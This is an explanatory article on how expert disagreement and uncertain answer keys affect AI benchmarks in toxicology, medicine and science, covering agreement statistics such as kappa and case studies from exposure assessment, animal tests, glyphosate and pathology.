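# Expert disagreement and label uncertainty in evaluating AI models on frontier science

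## What is ground truth in an evaluation, and how is expert agreement measured?

To evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) model, researchers give it questions or cases, compare its output with answers that people wrote beforehand, and report how often the two match. A collection of questions and answers published so that many models can take the same test is called a benchmark. Testing against prepared answers rarely causes trouble in a school examination, where the teacher knows the answers, but it is harder in toxicology, medicine and research-level science. In these fields, few people are qualified to write the answers, those people often disagree, and some of what they write is wrong. A model that answers correctly where the expert was mistaken is marked wrong, so the score depends on the expert's answers as well as on the model.

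An *item* is one question or case in an evaluation, such as "Does this chemical damage DNA?" The *answer key* holds the answers that the benchmark treats as correct. The *grader* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output passes, and the score is usually the share of items that pass. The *reference* is whatever the grader compares the output with. It may be a single answer from the key, a list of criteria for a long answer (a *rubric*), a set of probabilities over the possible answers, or the result of a measurement.

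Machine-learning researchers usually call the reference "ground truth", which Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) define as the labels that people assume to be correct when they train and evaluate models. Some references deserve much more trust than others. Some rest on a measured outcome. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* retells the story of a livestock competition where people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight, measured independently on scales, was 1,198. In mathematics, a proof also establishes the answer independently of people's guesses. A panel's vote is weaker because it records what experts believe. The answer that most of the panel chose is the *majority label*. If the panel discusses its disagreements, or a further expert decides, the process is called *adjudication*.

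Often there is no panel, and the answer key records the answer of whoever wrote or labelled the item. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) reported that the vast majority of examples, often more than 90%, usually have only one labeller, and that several people label only a small subset to measure their agreement.

These categories overlap. Dermatologists treat histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, as the gold standard for diagnosing a skin lesion. A label backed by a biopsy resembles a measurement, but it also depends on a pathologist's reading of the slide, and *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that histopathology achieves only moderate agreement. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) describes how a typical answer key is produced. The patient has a condition, and a photograph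 captures part of the evidence for it. Several doctors give opinions based on the photograph, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote turns those opinions into one label. The evaluation then compares the model's answer with that label and treats the label as though it were the patient's actual condition.

### Why experts disagree

The simplest cause of disagreement is a mistake about a question whose answer is known. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish occasional slips from persistent gaps in knowledge. A tired or distracted annotator might reject a claim they marked true on another occasion, such as that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. An annotator without medical expertise might always reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures.

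Sometimes people disagree because an item is *underspecified*, meaning that it leaves out something needed to determine its answer. Another of their examples asks annotators to mark "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" as true, false or unverifiable. The claim does not identify the study, so one careful reader can defend "unverifiable" while another says "false". A question that asks for the boiling point of water without giving the pressure is also underspecified.

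Experts can also agree on every fact but differ over conventions. Aroyo and Welty asked people to name the relation between gadolinium agents and the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis in a sentence about patients with kidney failure. Some chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". They agreed on the medicine but differed on where one category ended and the other began. Similarly, one toxicologist may call a chemical a hazard because it does harm at some dose, while a colleague reserves the word for chemicals that do harm at doses people actually encounter.

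More fundamentally, experts can disagree about what the evidence shows. Suppose a solvent causes liver tumours in mice at high doses but none in rats, and no one has studied exposed workers. Two toxicologists who have read every study and use their terms in the same way can still disagree about whether the solvent is likely to cause cancer in people, because they give the mouse result different weight.

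Finally, the information in front of the expert may not determine the answer. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained neural networks of five designs to classify magnified photographs of skin lesions and picked out images that all of them got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years in the field, then examined 190 of these difficult images and 80 control images that all the networks had classified correctly. They had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because the pictures were blurred or otherwise poor. Agreement between their majority diagnoses and the dataset's labels, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.61 for the controls and 0.08 for the difficult images. Wrong labels may explain part of this drop, because a search for images where every network contradicts the label will also find mislabeled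 images. But agreement among the dermatologists, which does not depend on the labels, was also lower for the difficult images, at 0.275 compared with 0.456 for the controls.

Stutz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about the right label. *Annotation uncertainty* comes from having too few judgements, or from careless or unreliable ones, such as plain mistakes. More raters, better training or a better labelling tool will reduce it. *Inherent uncertainty* remains for any expert because the available information does not determine the answer, as when a photograph is blurred.

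The remaining causes are harder to classify as either inherent or annotation uncertainty. An underspecified item leaves every rater in doubt, and recruiting more raters doesn't help, so the uncertainty is inherent for them. But the question's writer could quickly remove it by adding the missing detail, such as the pressure. Stutz and colleagues also count categories that a field has not agreed on as inherent uncertainty, but if a panel has settled its definitions and one member misreads them, the uncertainty comes from the annotation. When the evidence is contested, the uncertainty is inherent only at a given date, because relabelling cannot resolve it today but a new study may do so next year. Some of it will turn out to be annotation uncertainty if half the panel had not read the existing studies.

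Usually nobody can tell from a disagreement alone what caused it. If three doctors give three different diagnoses from a photograph, they may have been careless, or the photograph may have been too unclear to diagnose from. Large panels make the cause easier to infer. Stutz and colleagues studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, using labels from about 50 people for each test image. For 178 images, the labels still left real doubt about which answer would rank first. With that many labels, a shortage of raters is an unlikely explanation, and the pictures themselves are probably ambiguous. Few scientific benchmarks can afford 50 experts per item.

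Chew and colleagues describe a label as the true answer plus error from three sources: the item's difficulty, the rater's lasting tendencies, and the moment of labelling. The last of these can be detected only when the same person labels the same item twice. *Intra-rater reliability* is the extent to which one expert repeats a judgement on a second look, and *inter-rater reliability* is the extent to which different experts agree. Intra-rater reliability is not always high. McHugh's 2012 tutorial on agreement statistics cites a study of bone X-rays in which the coefficients for single readers ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

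### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but raters who label at random can score well on it. *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (Hallgren, 2012) gives the example of two raters who label patients as depressed at random. They will agree on 50% of patients if each applies the label to half of them, and on 82% if each applies it to only 10%, because both will say "not depressed" 81% of the time and "depressed" 1% of the time.

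Jacob Cohen proposed the usual correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each of the two raters kept the same overall proportions of labels but assigned them at random. The numerator is therefore the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

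Suppose two toxicologists classify the same 100 chemicals. Both say "hazard" on 5 and "no hazard" on 85, so they agree on 90. They split on the other 10, with each toxicologist alone in saying "hazard" on 5. Each has then used "hazard" 10 times and "no hazard" 90 times. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. With a different mix of chemicals, both might say "hazard" on 45 and "no hazard" on 45, and split on the other 10 in the same way. They still agree on 90, but each toxicologist now uses each label 50 times, so chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80.

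| | Hazards rare | Hazards common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hazard | 5 | 45 |
| Both say no hazard | 85 | 45 |
| They split | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Hallgren calls this the prevalence problem and regards the low values it produces as unrepresentative. But calling it a problem is premature if the rare label is the one that matters, so it is worth checking the counts again.

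When hazards were rare, at least one toxicologist called 15 chemicals hazardous, but both agreed on only 5 of them. When hazards were common, at least one called 55 hazardous, and both agreed on 45. Anyone who wants to find the dangerous chemicals therefore learns more from the kappa of 0.44 in the rare case than from the 90% raw agreement.

Kappa can be negative even when percent agreement is high. If the two toxicologists each flag 10 of the 100 chemicals but never the same one, they agree on 80, chance agreement is still 82%, and kappa is −0.11. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), an evaluation of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a similar result. On one rating scale, the scores matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the scores fell in one category. In the same evaluation, linearly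 weighted kappa was 0.91 for a count that spread over many values.

Published scales for interpreting kappa conflict. The common scale of Landis and Koch labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff, who worked on text analysis, advised researchers to discount conclusions below 0.67 and to draw firm ones only above 0.80. The toxicologists' 0.44 is therefore "moderate" to Landis and Koch but too low to support a conclusion by Krippendorff's standard. McHugh adds that kappa's chance correction is doubtful because it estimates how often raters would match if they guessed on every item, which trained experts seldom do. She recommends reporting percent agreement and kappa together. Reporting the table of counts is better still, since readers can calculate both figures from it.

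### More than two raters, and numbers instead of labels

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If four of six dermatologists say "melanoma" and two say "mole", 7 of the 15 pairs of doctors agree (6 among the four, 1 between the two), so agreement on that item is 7/15, or 0.47. The researcher averages this over all items and corrects for chance with Cohen's formula, estimating chance agreement from the overall share of each label.

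Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings, which suits projects where no expert has time for every item. The researcher also chooses how much each disagreement counts. On a scale from "not toxic" to "highly toxic", for example, a gap of three steps can count more than a gap of one. Weighted kappa can also count larger gaps more heavily when there are two raters.

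For numerical ratings, such as an estimated dose, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

intraclass correlation = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives a made-up example with measurements of how far the lower spine bends. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / 22.4, or 0.43. The coefficient has a version of the prevalence problem. If all the patients bent by nearly the same amount, the true variance would shrink and the coefficient would fall, even if the errors stayed the same size.

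There are ten forms of the intraclass correlation, and the choice of form changes the result. A rater who always scores two points above a colleague is perfectly consistent with that colleague but does not agree with them in absolute terms. The average of several raters is more reliable than any one rater, so a coefficient for a panel's mean is a poor guide to the reliability of a single expert's rating.

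### High concordance and low kappa at a shipyard

*Inter-Rater Agreement for a Retrospective Exposure Assessment* (Seel, Zaebst and colleagues, 2007) shows how far these measures can diverge with real experts. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health wanted to know whether radiation had caused lung cancer at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine. They had to allow for asbestos, welding fumes, chromium and nickel, but had almost no air measurements that they could match to particular jobs. They therefore relied on three industrial hygienists, specialists in workplace exposure, each with 25 years of experience of the yard. Each hygienist independently rated 3,519 combinations of workshop, job and time period, using five levels of intensity for asbestos, from "background" to "high", and three for the other substances. Ratings counted as concordant if they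 differed by no more than one level.

| Substance | Concordance | Kappa, all three raters | Weighted kappa, raters 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 90.6% | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Welding fumes | 77.9% | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Chromium | 99.3% | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Nickel | 99.3% | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The chromium ratings follow the same pattern as the toxicologists' example. Rater 2 put 3,444 of the 3,519 combinations at background level and rater 3 put 3,481 there, so the two must have given the same rating at least about 97% of the time, even if they never rated the same combination above background. Their kappa is low because they seldom agreed on which combinations were above background.

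For welding fumes, however, the concordance figure overstates the panel's agreement. Rater 1 placed only 1,192 combinations at background level, against 3,382 for rater 3. Given their totals, these two raters can have chosen the same level for at most 38% of the combinations. Concordance was still 77.9%, because the scale had three levels and ratings one level apart counted as concordant, so only "background" against "high" was discordant. Follow-up meetings revealed that the gap arose because rater 1 had read the instructions differently, and had given high exposures to supervisors of heavily exposed trades so as not to miss the workers under them. Discussion removed this annotation uncertainty, and the final estimates were close to those of raters 2 and 3. Seel and colleagues concluded that they should have had the panel practise on a small part of the task first, and repeat some ratings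 to check intra-rater reliability.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The hygienists settled all their large differences, but Seel and colleagues still named the inability to validate the estimates as their major weakness. No agreement statistic could have validated them. Cohen himself wrote, as quoted by McHugh, that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

If two raters work independently and each is right on 90% of yes/no items, both are right on 81% of the items and both are wrong on 1%. They agree in both cases, because each item has only one wrong answer, so their agreement is 82%. On the other 18%, one rater is right and the other is wrong. McHugh treats percent agreement as the percentage of the data that is correct, which would make 18% of these answers wrong, when each rater is wrong on only 10%. Agreement would also be 82% if each rater were wrong on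 90% of the items, so percent agreement alone doesn't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong.

Kappa does not fix this problem. If half the chemicals in the set are hazards, the two 90% raters have a kappa of 0.64. If only one in ten is a hazard, their kappa falls to 0.39, even though they are still 90% accurate on both hazards and non-hazards.

The calculation also assumes that the raters make their mistakes independently, and experts who learned from the same textbooks may not. If two raters give the same wrong answer on 10% of the items and are right on the rest, they agree on every item and kappa is 1, even though a tenth of their answers are wrong. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule,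 into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it, so a majority label from that panel would have missed the gorilla.

Experts can make the same mistake because of what they know. Aroyo and Welty gave medical experts a sentence about the first physician to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease that accompanies it. The experts marked the sentence as stating that one causes the other, because they knew this to be true. Lay readers did not, because they took the words literally. James warns that a uniform group of experts may reach high agreement and amplify its shared biases. In Aroyo and Welty's experience, stricter instructions also removed disagreement without improving quality, because they forced people to make choices they did not believe were valid.

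### Is disagreement noise or information?

Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement "is not noise but signal". People agreed completely about a sentence that plainly calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence on using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, which only hints that antibiotics treat typhus. The researchers inferred from the amount of disagreement how clearly each sentence expressed this relation. They concluded from such cases that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus.

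Plank takes a more moderate position in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). She distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation in labels, and accepts a single ground truth for questions on which people strongly agree, such as the capital of Italy. For other questions, she wants dataset builders to release every annotator's label and evaluations to use *soft labels*, which give each possible answer a probability instead of naming one as correct.

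The opposing view is that a scientific question has one answer, whatever experts say. Kucharski contrasts the ox, whose weight anyone could verify, with labels for the emotion in a piece of text, and quotes the columnist Marilyn vos Savant's remark that "math answers aren't determined by votes". On this view, a solvent either causes cancer in people at a given dose or it does not, and disagreement on a panel is evidence about the experts rather than the solvent.

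Relativism about truth seems wrong for scientific items. Much of the case for it comes from questions about language, taste or values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), for instance, uses the word "signal" only for disagreement that arises when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Even the typhus example concerns what a sentence expresses, not whether antibiotics treat typhus. Disagreement among scientists can still be informative, since a question can have one answer while the evidence available today leaves careful experts divided four to two. An answer key that keeps only the majority label discards this division, which may be the only sign in the data that the item is unclear or the evidence is thin.

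## How often do toxicologists and clinicians disagree?

Toxicologists seldom see a chemical harm anyone, so they rely on other people's experiments, estimates of exposure, and animal tests. Researchers have measured how much experts agree when they judge a study or an exposure, and how often an animal test gives the same result when repeated. The results range from near-complete agreement to little better than chance. Agreement among clinicians varies almost as widely, even though they can examine the patient or a tissue sample.

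### Judging whether to trust a study

Before toxicologists weigh a study, they have to decide whether it is reliable. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed a checklist for this, ToxRTool, in 2009. In *Evaluation of the ToxRTool's ability to rate the reliability of toxicological data* (2015), Segal, Makris and colleagues had eight scientists use it to rate the same 20 journal articles on chemicals that harm the thyroid. Segal and colleagues measured agreement with the Finn coefficient and AC1, two alternatives to kappa that are less affected when most ratings fall into one category. The scientists agreed less as the quality of the articles declined. They disagreed mainly because some criteria were subjective and others unclear. The ratings also depend mostly on how fully an article describes the study, so scientists who agree that a study is reliable may mainly be agreeing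 that it is well reported.

Roth, Zilliacus and Beronius (2021), in *Development of the SciRAP Approach for Evaluating the Reliability and Relevance*, tested a similar tool for assessing laboratory experiments on cells. Thirty-one experts from regulators, industry and universities each rated the same three studies, one of which exposed human kidney cells to a mould toxin. The tool had 23 criteria for how well a study was reported, 15 for its methods and 4 for its relevance. For two of the three studies, every expert who rated the item agreed on whether the paper stated the length of treatment, and likewise on whether it named its funders. The experts agreed less about methods, with ratings varying widely on seven of the 15 method criteria for the first study, nine for the second and one for the third.

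The experts also disagreed in all three cases about whether the tested concentrations were relevant. The item was underspecified, and several experts complained that they couldn't judge relevance without knowing what risk assessment the study was for. Roth and colleagues noticed that criteria that combined several questions left more room for interpretation. These counts are only a rough guide, because Roth and colleagues ran the exercise to improve the tool rather than to measure inter-rater reliability, and they chose their cut-off for "high variability" arbitrarily.

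*Making the most of expert judgment in hazard and risk assessment* (2017) describes similar differences among Nordic experts in workshop exercises. It recommends structuring expert judgement and making it transparent, because eliminating it would be neither possible nor desirable.

### Judging who was exposed

Like the hygienists at the Portsmouth shipyard, the three industrial hygienists in *Inter-Rater Reliability of Assessed Prenatal Maternal Occupational Exposures* (Rocheleau, Lawson and colleagues, 2011) had to reconstruct exposures that nobody had measured. Mothers in a large US study of birth defects had described by telephone the jobs they held around the time of pregnancy, and the hygienists had to decide from these descriptions which jobs involved exposure to certain chemicals. The hygienists had 17 to 27 years of experience and practised together on 100 sample jobs. Two of them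 then rated each substance independently, though not always the same two.

| Substance | Both say exposed | Both say not exposed | They split | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinated solvents | 336 | 6,966 | 427 | 0.59 |
| Cadmium | 30 | 7,630 | 68 | 0.46 |
| Polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons | 77 | 7,401 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Nickel compounds | 18 | 7,690 | 19 | 0.65 |
| Elemental nickel | 3 | 7,705 | 19 | 0.24 |

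The raters agreed on 94.5% of the 7,729 jobs for chlorinated solvents and on more than 99% for cadmium, but in almost all of these cases they agreed that there was no exposure. Of the 98 jobs that at least one rater thought involved cadmium, both raters thought so for only 30.

In 425 of the 427 disagreements over solvents, the same hygienist said "exposed" and the other said "not exposed". Of 369 jobs in personal care and service, one hygienist marked 96 as exposed and the other marked none. Careless mistakes would have gone in both directions, so the two hygienists probably used different thresholds for exposure or made different assumptions about the workplaces. The job descriptions didn't mention ventilation or hygiene practices, and Rocheleau and colleagues point out that small differences in such assumptions can greatly affect agreement when exposure is slight.

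About a year later, all three hygienists met to settle the ratings. They resolved most of the solvent splits as "not exposed". They also changed to "not exposed" 149 of the 336 jobs (44%) that both raters had independently rated exposed, having decided during the meeting that they needed to know more about how cleaning solvents had changed over the years. For polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, which form when fuel or tar burns, they reclassified as exposed 86 jobs that both raters had rated not exposed. Without measurements, Rocheleau and colleagues could not check whether the consensus was closer to the truth than the original ratings. But a benchmark that accepted an answer whenever two experts independently agreed would have kept all the agreed ratings that these experts later rejected.

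The meeting did help the hygienists agree on the next batch of nearly 5,000 jobs. Kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.81 for chlorinated solvents and from 0.55 to 0.92 for Stoddard solvent, a petroleum solvent used in dry cleaning. It fell for the rarest exposures, such as nickel compounds (from 0.65 to 0.30), but with so few exposed jobs, a handful of disagreements can change kappa a lot.

### Do explicit rules make experts more accurate?

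Toxicologists agree far more often when they apply the Cramer classification, a decision tree that sorts chemicals into three classes of presumed toxicity. Most of its 33 yes/no questions are about the molecule's structure. When nobody has tested a chemical, regulators can use its class to choose an exposure level below which they don't expect harm. *Evaluating the consistency of judgments* compared the classes that up to four groups of industry and academic experts had assigned to more than 3,000 compounds. The groups agreed at least 97% of the time.

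This is a raw percentage, so some of the agreement is due to chance, but a decision tree should help. Someone rating how toxic a molecule looks must choose which features matter, how much weight to give them and where to set the cutoffs. The designers of the Cramer scheme made those choices in advance, so users only have to answer narrow questions, such as whether the substance is a normal constituent of the body.

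Even so, the experts agreed with software versions of the scheme only about 70% of the time. Some mismatches came from coding faults, some from changes in a revised version of the tree, and others from different readings of the rules. The experts therefore probably agreed so closely with each other partly because they shared habits of interpretation that the written rules don't contain.

The comparison sets one classification against another, not against toxicity data, so it doesn't show whether the classes are correct. Suppose a rule gives the right answer for 80% of chemicals. People who apply it faithfully will always agree. Two toxicologists who use their own judgement, and are each independently right 85% of the time, will agree on only 74.5% of yes/no questions, though each is more accurate than the rule. Explicit rules do improve accuracy if they are good and people mostly depart from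 them by mistake.

### How often do animal tests give the same result?

Animal tests are a natural way to check a rule or an expert, and regulators have long treated them as the gold standard, but their results vary too. *Quantifying the Reproducibility and Variability of In Vivo Guideline Toxicology Studies*, a 2025 conference poster by Kreutz, Karmaus and colleagues from US agencies and other institutions, collected analyses of chemicals that laboratories had tested more than once. Repeat tests put a chemical in the same hazard category between 15% and 94% of the time, depending on the test and the category.

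Both extremes come from the Draize eye test, which dates from 1944. A laboratory puts the chemical in the eyes of one to three rabbits, scores the damage, and follows the animals for up to 21 days to see whether they recover. Category 1 means serious or irreversible damage. Category 2A means irritation that heals within 21 days, and category 2B means milder irritation that heals within 7. Other chemicals get no category.

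Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, extracted test results from the safety files that companies submit to the European Chemicals Agency. They found 491 substances with at least two tests and a result they could assign to a category. Each row below takes one test result and gives the chance of each result in another test of the same substance.

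| First result | Second: 1 | Second: 2A | Second: 2B | Second: no category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (serious damage) | 73.0% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 2A (irritation) | 4.2% | 32.9% | 3.5% | 59.4% |
| 2B (mild irritation) | 0.2% | 4.0% | 15.5% | 80.2% |
| No category | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 93.9% |

A chemical that seriously damaged rabbits' eyes in one test had about a one in ten chance of appearing harmless in another. Results in the milder categories were much less reproducible. After a test put a chemical in category 2B (mild irritation), another test gave the same result less than one time in six. Of the 86 substances with at least one 2B result, 77 also had a test that found no irritation.

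The 93.9% figure for harmless chemicals is high partly because about three quarters of the substances in Luechtefeld and colleagues' wider dataset were non-irritants. A second test would therefore usually find no irritation, whatever the first had found. A 2B result seems to carry almost no information, because substances with one 2B result showed no irritation in a second test 80% of the time, roughly the rate expected for a substance picked at random.

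The mild categories are hard to assign consistently because little separates them from a clean result. Barroso, Pfannenbecker and colleagues (2017), in *Cosmetics Europe compilation of historical serious eye damage/eye irritation in vivo data*, describe borderline studies in which one score in one animal often decides between category 2 and no category. The scores also involve judgement, since an observer has to decide how red or swollen an eye is.

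*Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus et al., March 2026) is a fuller version of the review and draws on 27 publications. It reports the same Draize figures and concludes that repeat tests of most kinds rarely matched more than 75% of the time. Skin irritation tests followed a similar pattern, with repeat results matching 86% of the time for the most severe category, 92% for the mildest, and 64% and 45% for the two in between. In two analyses of cancer studies, results in rats and mice agreed for 36% and 74% of chemicals, but the disagreements reflect real differences between the species as well as unreliable testing.

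Karmaus and colleagues also suggest that merging categories 2A and 2B makes the Draize test more reproducible, citing two analyses that merged them and found reproducibility of 71% and 88%. Merging probably explains little of the increase. In the table above, a chemical with a 2A result had only a 36% chance of getting 2A or 2B the next time, and one with a 2B result had a 20% chance, because most of the changes were to "no category". The higher figures come from different data. One analysis covered only 42 substances, 7 of them in the merged category, and the other used modelled values.

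PETA Science Consortium International, which opposes animal testing, paid for part of the work in these reviews, although the figures come from earlier publications. The guidelines also let laboratories vary details such as the animal strain or the liquid that carries the chemical, so a "repeat" was often a slightly different experiment. Karmaus and colleagues warn that a variable test is not necessarily invalid.

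Even so, the variation limits how well any method can score against animal results. Luechtefeld and colleagues built simple decision trees that predicted eye irritation from a chemical's other hazard labels. The two best trees were 68% and 73% accurate, averaged over irritants and non-irritants, which the researchers considered comparable with the rabbit test. A model that calls a 2B chemical harmless is marked wrong, even though a repeat rabbit test would probably also find the chemical harmless.

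### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup and the most widely used herbicide in the world. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has maintained that it is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

The usual explanation is that the two agencies answered different questions. IARC assesses *hazard*, meaning whether something can cause cancer at some level of exposure. It puts red meat in the same group as glyphosate because its groups reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. A regulator also has to assess *risk*, the chance of harm at people's actual exposure levels. A chemical can be a hazard and pose little risk, so both agencies could in principle be right.

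This explains only part of the disagreement. The EPA's phrase is one of the hazard categories in the agency's cancer guidelines, so the two agencies do disagree on the narrower question of whether glyphosate can cause cancer.

They also used different evidence. IARC considered only publicly available studies, while the EPA also counted unpublished ones that manufacturers had submitted for product approval. IARC gave more weight to commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while the EPA focused on glyphosate alone. Since then, a large 2017 study of US agricultural workers has found no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma or other cancers. But *Journal Retracts Hallmark Glyphosate Safety Study, Increasing Cancer Concerns* (Henderson, 2026) reports the retraction of a review from 2000 that regulators had relied on as evidence of safety.

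In late 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services asked scientists at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) to review the evidence again. They released their reviews in November 2026. According to Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026), one found an association between glyphosate-based herbicides and blood cancers in people, and another found that glyphosate caused several types of tumour in laboratory animals.

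The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against the EPA's position, argues in its press release *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) that the reviewers used the same evidence as the EPA and differed mainly in their protocols for assessing it. If that is right, the reviewers and the EPA disagree because they weighed the evidence differently. The Center also acknowledges that the reviewers found some inconsistency in the human studies. The blogger Health Nerd read the same documents and concluded in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) that they contain no new data and offer little support for a link.

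The NIEHS reviewers originally planned to end with a formal conclusion about the level of evidence for cancer. According to NIEHS's *Protocol Development* page, they dropped this step when they decided to publish the work as journal articles. NIEHS therefore has no formal classification to compare with IARC's, although press coverage might suggest otherwise.

On 5 December 2026, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) described researchers as still divided. The EPA (2026) had invited the public to suggest further studies until 24 September. *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reports that the agency agreed that month to work with the health department on the evidence, and that it expects to finish an updated risk assessment early in 2027. In June, the US Supreme Court blocked thousands of claims that Roundup's maker had failed to warn users about cancer (Whitehurst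 and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*). The ruling concerned legal liability and didn't settle the scientific question.

"How did IARC classify glyphosate in 2015?" is a fair benchmark question because it has one answer that anyone can look up. A benchmark shouldn't include "Is glyphosate carcinogenic?", which doesn't distinguish hazard from risk or glyphosate from the products that contain it. Even a more precise version would have no answer that the expert bodies all accept.

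### Pathologists and psychiatrists

Pathologists examine breast biopsies under a microscope and classify them, from least to most severe, as harmless tissue, *atypia* (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), cancer confined to the milk ducts, or invasive cancer. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 US pathologists with the consensus of three experienced specialists. Each pathologist diagnosed 60 cases, using one slide per case. The pathologists matched the consensus in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings, but in only 48% of readings where the consensus was atypia.

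Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had 49 of these pathologists read the same slides again at least nine months later.

| Diagnosis | Matched the specialists' consensus (Elmore and colleagues) | Same pathologist repeated the diagnosis (Jackson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no atypia | 87% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% |
| Cancer confined to the ducts | 84% | 84% |
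| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% |

Pathologists who diagnosed atypia gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time when they read the slide again. Two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time. Since most of the disagreement remains when one person reads the slide twice, most of it can't come from lasting differences between pathologists, such as stricter or looser personal standards. The three specialists who supplied the reference diagnoses all agreed on only 75% of cases before discussing them.

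In the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, between four hours and two weeks apart. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. Kappa was 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry.

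The figure for depression is low even though the manual's definition, like the Cramer scheme, is an explicit rule. A patient must have at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. A chemist can read the answers to most of Cramer's questions from a structural formula, but a clinician has to judge each symptom from a conversation. Patients may also describe themselves differently a week later, so some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the clinicians heard, not in how they interpreted it.

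### Why borderline cases are the hardest

In most of these studies, experts and tests agree about clear cases and disagree about those in between. This pattern follows from a simple model in which each reading equals the item's true severity plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the item lies exactly on the boundary between two categories, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side, so two readings agree only half the time. If it lies two units beyond the last boundary, two readings agree about 96% of the time.

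Middle categories have a further disadvantage because readers can err in either direction. If a middle category is one unit wide, readers will place even an item at its exact centre there only 38% of the time. Atypia is a middle category, and the pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study gave atypia cases a milder diagnosis in 35% of readings and a more serious one in 17%.

The model also accounts for an exception in which the middle categories are the most reproducible. When laboratories measure the dose of a chemical that kills half of the rats, the EPA's two middle categories are 67% and 80% reproducible, compared with 58% for the most toxic category and 55% for the least toxic. The 80% category runs from 500 to 5,000 milligrams per kilogram, a tenfold range, whereas Karmaus and colleagues put the uncertainty of a measured lethal dose at a factor of about 1.7 either way. Most chemicals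 in that category are therefore well inside it, while many in the outer categories probably lie close to a boundary. Reproducibility depends more on how far chemicals lie from a boundary than on whether their category is extreme.

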